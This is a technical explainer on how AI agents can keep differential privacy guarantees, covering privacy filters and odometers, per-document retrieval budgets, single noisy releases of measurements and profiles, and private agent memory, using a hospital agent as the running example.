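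## Which agent designs could keep a guarantee?

An agent can keep a differential privacy guarantee if everything an outsider sees comes from mechanisms whose privacy losses add up to a known total. The table lists five designs intended to do this, with the ε used in their main tests.

| Design | What it protects | ε | Who may see the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents, released once | One document | 10 | Anyone |
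| A separate budget for each document | One document | 10 | Anyone who asks questions |
| Noise added once to each measurement | Small differences in one person's measurements | 0.1 per release, for each small step in value | Outside services that receive the numbers |
| A user profile, released once | The values that the user withholds | 2 to 8,192 | The company that runs the answering model |
| Memory that only selects from fixed instructions | Everything stored about one attribute, such as diabetes | 2 | An app that questions the agent |

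None of them covers a full run of the hospital's agent, but each could cover part of one.

### One release that agents can reuse

In the simplest design, the agent has no access to the original notes. It works only from a single DP release, such as noisy counts or synthetic notes, so all its steps, retries and messages are post-processing.

The drawback is that the hospital has to decide what the agent will need before anyone asks a question. If the release gives only the number of falls on each ward, the agent can't find out whether they happened at night. It also can't look up one patient, explain an unexpected rise or learn anything from notes written since the release. A new release that includes the old notes adds to the privacy loss for those notes.

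Synthetic documents contain full sentences but can lose facts from the originals. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a collection of Wikipedia articles with synthetic documents made by private evolution. In many of their tests, a model answered questions worse with these documents than with none, even at ε = 200. For one model and one set of trivia questions, raising ε from 10 to 200 made the synthetic text more like the originals but led to fewer correct answers. This is probably because private evolution aims for overall resemblance and doesn't try to preserve particular facts.

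The guarantee also depends on which change to the documents it covers. Zhang examines a system that releases synthetic documents at ε = 10 and δ = 0.001 for adding or removing one document. For replacing one document with another, the general conversion gives a δ of 22, which is too large to guarantee anything.

### Privacy filters and odometers

An agent that queries the notes as it works needs a way to limit its total privacy loss. A privacy filter does this by blocking any call that would take the total above a limit the hospital fixed in advance. If the limit is ε = 5 and the agent has made calls at ε = 2, 1.5 and 1, the filter blocks another call at ε = 1 but allows one at ε = 0.5. The agent may choose each ε after seeing earlier results, because the sum stays within 5 whatever it chooses.

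A filter can also track privacy loss in zCDP, where the total ε grows more slowly over many small calls. With a limit of ρ = 0.5, the run has a guarantee of ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, no matter how the agent divides ρ among its calls. The agent therefore doesn't have to fix the ε of each call in advance, as the usual advanced composition theorem requires.

A privacy odometer gives a running bound on the loss so far and sets no fixed limit, so it suits runs whose length nobody can predict. The bound has to hold at every step at once, because an agent that decides when to stop might do so when the actual loss is unusually high. According to Lin and colleagues, this requirement makes the bound slightly looser than one for a fixed schedule. The hospital could use an odometer to learn after a run that ε reached 9, but it would need a filter to promise patients a limit before the run.

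### Why the guarantee has to cover the stopping rule

People outside the hospital may notice when an agent stops. Suppose the program counts a higher ε against the privacy budget whenever a search finds notes about serious errors. A run that ends after 10 calls instead of 50 then reveals that the hospital has such notes, even if every answer was private. The rule for choosing ε is safe if it uses only public settings and earlier DP outputs, and the same is true of an agent's own decision to stop.

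*AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a related result for a program that answers some questions on the user's device and sends others to a remote model. If changing one sensitive word in a question can change with certainty where the question is answered, the program's choice cannot satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε with δ below 1/2. The program can protect the choice by sometimes reversing it at random, but at ε = 1 it would have to choose wrongly 27% of the time.

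AVEC also uses an odometer to track a whole session. Gaikwad tested AVEC only in simulations with invented users and no live language model, so the results provide little evidence about the quality of its answers.

### Answering 100 questions under one budget

The private retrieval methods described earlier protect one answer at a time, so 100 answers at ε = 10 have a total ε of 1,000. Wu and colleagues reduce the total by giving each document its own filter, since most documents are relevant to only a few questions.

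For every question, the program scores the documents for relevance. It subtracts the question's ε from the budget of each document that scores above a fixed threshold and has enough budget left. It then passes the most relevant of these documents to a version of Koga and colleagues' voting method, which writes the answer. Once a document's budget is gone, the program leaves it out of all later searches. The threshold has to be fixed because the amount subtracted from a document's budget must depend only on that document's text and budget, not on which other documents are in the collection.

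In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question, which kept the total privacy loss at ε = 10 for 100 questions. One test used about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. A Mistral model with private access to these conversations gave answers closer to the doctors' replies than the same model without access. The researchers measured similarity in meaning, though, so the answers could still contain medical errors.

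They also ran a membership inference attack that asked 30 questions about each target document. The attacker scored about 0.6 against ordinary retrieval and 0.5 against the private version, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is a weak test of the private version's protection because the attack hardly worked even against ordinary retrieval.

Follow-up questions are the bigger problem for an agent. The table shows what share of the documents used were among the 50 most relevant to the question.

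| Questions | Fixed threshold | Threshold chosen privately for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated general questions | 79% | 93% |
| Unrelated trivia questions | 72% | 95% |
| Chains of related questions | 18% | 41% |

An agent's questions are usually more like the last row. If the hospital's agent asks which wards had more falls and then asks why, answering the first question may use up the notes needed for the second. Repeating a question has the same effect, because only the first answer can draw on the best documents. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the model its earlier answers as extra documents, which uses no extra privacy budget because those answers are already private. That helps with repeated questions, but earlier answers may not contain the information needed for a new one.

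The agent also can't tell outsiders which documents have used up their privacy budgets. As Zhang points out, the amount each document has used depends on the private collection, so the hospital has to keep its record of those amounts secret.

In *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a ledger that can be public. They group the private documents by public topics, release a noisy size for each group, and limit how many times each group can be used to answer questions. The system routes each question using only its wording, the topics and the noisy sizes, so routing reveals nothing further about the documents. It uses the documents only when a public model's prediction of the next word seems uncertain, and uses the public model alone once the question's budget runs out.

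Sun and colleagues report that their method gives better answers than earlier private retrieval methods under strict privacy budgets. But a public model can give a wrong answer about a particular hospital with high confidence. If it answers this way that infections are the most common complication, the system may never check the notes, which might show that falls are more common.

### Adding noise once to related measurements

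Retrieval mostly concerns many people's records, but an agent may also send one patient's measurements to several outside services. If it adds fresh noise each time, the services can combine the results to get closer to the true values. Anshumaan and colleagues proposed RootGuard, which adds noise to each original measurement once and stores the result. The agent answers repeated requests with the stored values and calculates any derived values from them. For example, it calculates body mass index from the noisy height and weight, which causes no further privacy loss because it is post-processing.

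RootGuard can also give more of the budget to the measurements that matter most. If the agent knows the formula a service will use, it sets

εᵢ ∝ √(|hᵢ| × Dᵢ),

where hᵢ is how fast the formula's result changes with measurement i for an average patient, and Dᵢ is the width of that measurement's range.

If a formula uses three measurements and the agent expects seven requests at ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy budget is 0.7. Independent noise uses 0.1 on each request, while RootGuard can divide the 0.7 among the three measurements, or about 0.23 each on average. With budgets set this way, RootGuard reduced the average error in eight medical formulas from 20.3% to 7.8%. Sending more requests doesn't help an attacker, because RootGuard's answers contain no new noise to average out.

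Most of these experiments simulated the exchanges, but the researchers also ran 21,600 sessions in which an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano called the tools. The methods ranked in the same order as in the simulations, and the agent followed the procedure in every session.

Each ε still covers only one small step in a measurement's range, so the guarantee is weak for values that are far apart. The larger budget per measurement also means less noise, so a hospital that plans for many requests reveals more in the first answer, even if it never makes the later requests. RootGuard depends on the program finding every sensitive value. A blood test repeated next month produces a new value that needs new noise, and the method doesn't protect free text about the patient.

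### Releasing a profile once

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a single release to the personal profile that an assistant attaches to a user's requests. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The program copies the shared facts and replaces each withheld value with a category from a public list, such as a broad group of occupations, using the exponential mechanism to favour categories close to the true value.

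The guarantee covers all the withheld values together, against anyone who sees the released profile and already knows the shared facts. If ε = 2 and the user withholds four values, each gets ε = 0.5. The best-fitting category is then at most 28% more likely to be released than the worst, so the released value is almost random. Even at ε = 64, one user's internships in European cultural projects became "Plant and machine operators" in the simpler version of the system and "Clerical support workers" in the other. Such errors are tolerable when an assistant rephrases a letter, but a hospital shouldn't use such a profile for treatment.

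The second version also blurs shared facts that would reveal a withheld one, such as an occupation that points to a work history. In tests on 500 profiles at privacy budgets from 2 to 8,192, it kept 89% of the shared facts and disclosed 12–35% of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrote the whole profile had to lose at least 82% of the shared facts to disclose as little. DP-Fusion, which also follows the user's choices, did better on free-text profiles at budgets up to 256, but its disclosure rose from 9% at the smallest budget to 73% at the largest.

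An ε of 8,192 gives no useful guarantee, so the low disclosure at that setting must come from the broad categories rather than from differential privacy. The attacker in the tests could still infer many withheld values from what the user had shared, and such inferences don't count as a loss under the guarantee.

An agent can reuse one released profile for many tasks without further privacy loss, whereas ten fresh releases at ε = 2 add up to ε = 20. This works best with the simpler version. In the other version, which facts get blurred can depend on the request, so Li and colleagues warn that a release made for one task may not suit another.

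### Agents with lasting memory

Memory is harder to protect than a profile because the agent keeps adding to it and using it. Kim and colleagues keep the stored memories away from the model that writes the answers. A separate program takes a fixed public list of instructions, such as "give advice suitable for blood sugar control", scores each one against the memories, and picks one with the exponential mechanism. The answering model receives that instruction and the question.

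Each attribute, such as diabetes or debt, has its own filter. The program charges every attribute that the memories it reads could reveal. If the charge would take any attribute over its limit, the model gets a generic instruction instead. Which memories the program reads must not depend on their content, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that searches its memory by meaning.

The table shows results for 16-answer conversations with a Qwen model. The attacker's score is the same measure as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A judge model scored the advice from 0 to 1.

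| What the answering model receives | Attacker's score | Personal advice that the user needs | Personal advice that doesn't fit the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed generic instruction | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Raw memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Only the memories relevant to the task | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Raw memories, with a filter on the answers | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| A privately chosen instruction, ε = 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

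The private version seems to keep most of the benefit of memory. But at these settings each choice uses ε = 0.67, so what the agent remembers about an attribute can influence at most three of the 16 answers. Compared with the generic instruction, unsuitable advice increased almost as much as suitable advice. Raw memories had the same problem, so the test is a poor measure of how much benefit is lost to privacy. Privacy also fundamentally conflicts with tailoring, because if an app can't tell users with diabetes from users without it, its advice can't be much better tailored to those who have it.

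In their November 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues include these memory reads in a larger design for an agent that also rewrites its own prompt from experience. In their example, a booking assistant learns that its user can't attend evening appointments. This private fact appears in one example used to write new prompts, one example used to test them, and one stored memory.

To write a prompt privately, the program divides the examples into fixed groups and has a model use each group's examples to vote on each next word. It makes four candidate prompts with up to eight private calls each, uses the exponential mechanism to pick the one that does best on the test examples, and then reads the memory twice.

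| Step | Calculation | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Write four candidate prompts | 4 × 8 × 0.025 | 0.80 |
| Choose one of them | – | 0.30 |
| Read the memory | 2 × 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1.60 |

The εs add up because the same fact can affect every step. The 32 calls include failed attempts and retries, and if the calls run out, the program fills the gaps with a default prompt. With a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per call, the total δ is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Someone who was 50% sure of the fact could become at most about 83% sure after seeing the chosen prompt, the app's conversation and the booking.

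The guarantee limits which appointments the agent can book. Suppose the calendar offers two daytime slots and one evening slot. If the agent never books the evening slot for a user with the restriction, then under differential privacy it can book that slot for a user without the restriction with probability at most δ, which is less than one in a million. The agent in the example therefore ignores the evening slot for everybody. If it checked the raw memory before booking, the ε of 1.60 would no longer cover what the clinic sees.

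Lin and colleagues call these figures "analytical budgets", and nobody has run the complete agent. The evidence comes from separate tests of its parts, such as the memory experiment by Kim and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also ran a small test on learning users' preferences at ε = 16. Widening the protection from one piece of feedback to 16 pieces lowered accuracy from 79% to 57% on synthetic users and from 56% to 50% on real film ratings, where guessing would give 50%. A fact that recurs throughout a user's history would need this wider protection.

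Deleting a memory doesn't restore the privacy budget, because outsiders keep what they have already received. It may not remove the fact from the agent either. In one benchmark that Lin and colleagues cite, the information could still be reconstructed in 73.5% of synthetic profiles after the original memory was deleted. Also deleting everything derived from that memory reduced this to zero, but only because the test kept a complete record of what was derived from each memory.

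### Access limits and isolated execution

Access rules and isolated execution provide protections that differential privacy doesn't. An access rule can stop the hospital's agent from opening psychiatric notes when it is writing about falls. Isolated execution runs the program in a protected part of a processor, so the company that owns the computer can't read the data. Lin and colleagues describe Opal, a memory system that also hides which stored records the agent reads. The computer's owner can still see some activity, such as the type of operation, so an extra write made only for patients with a certain condition could reveal that condition.

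These measures can also make differential privacy easier to achieve. In the memory system, an agent that reads fewer memories has privacy loss counted against fewer attributes. Isolated execution can let the hospital check which program an outside company is running. Gaikwad proves that a certificate from the company listing only the program's privacy settings isn't enough, because two programs with the same settings can treat the data differently.

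However, none of this limits what an authorised output reveals. In the memory experiment, giving the model only the memories relevant to the task lowered the attacker's score from 0.84 to 0.83, because the relevant memories were the ones that revealed the attribute. Isolated execution has the same limitation, because even a perfectly isolated program can write Mrs Okafor's diagnosis in a report.

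The hospital could therefore divide the work between two agents. One would read the notes and help staff who are entitled to see them, for example by preparing the exact dose for the pharmacy. The other would write to the health authority and the drug supplier, using only DP releases and public information. The first agent must not send the second any text, or even a signal that something in the notes needs attention, unless a DP mechanism produced it.
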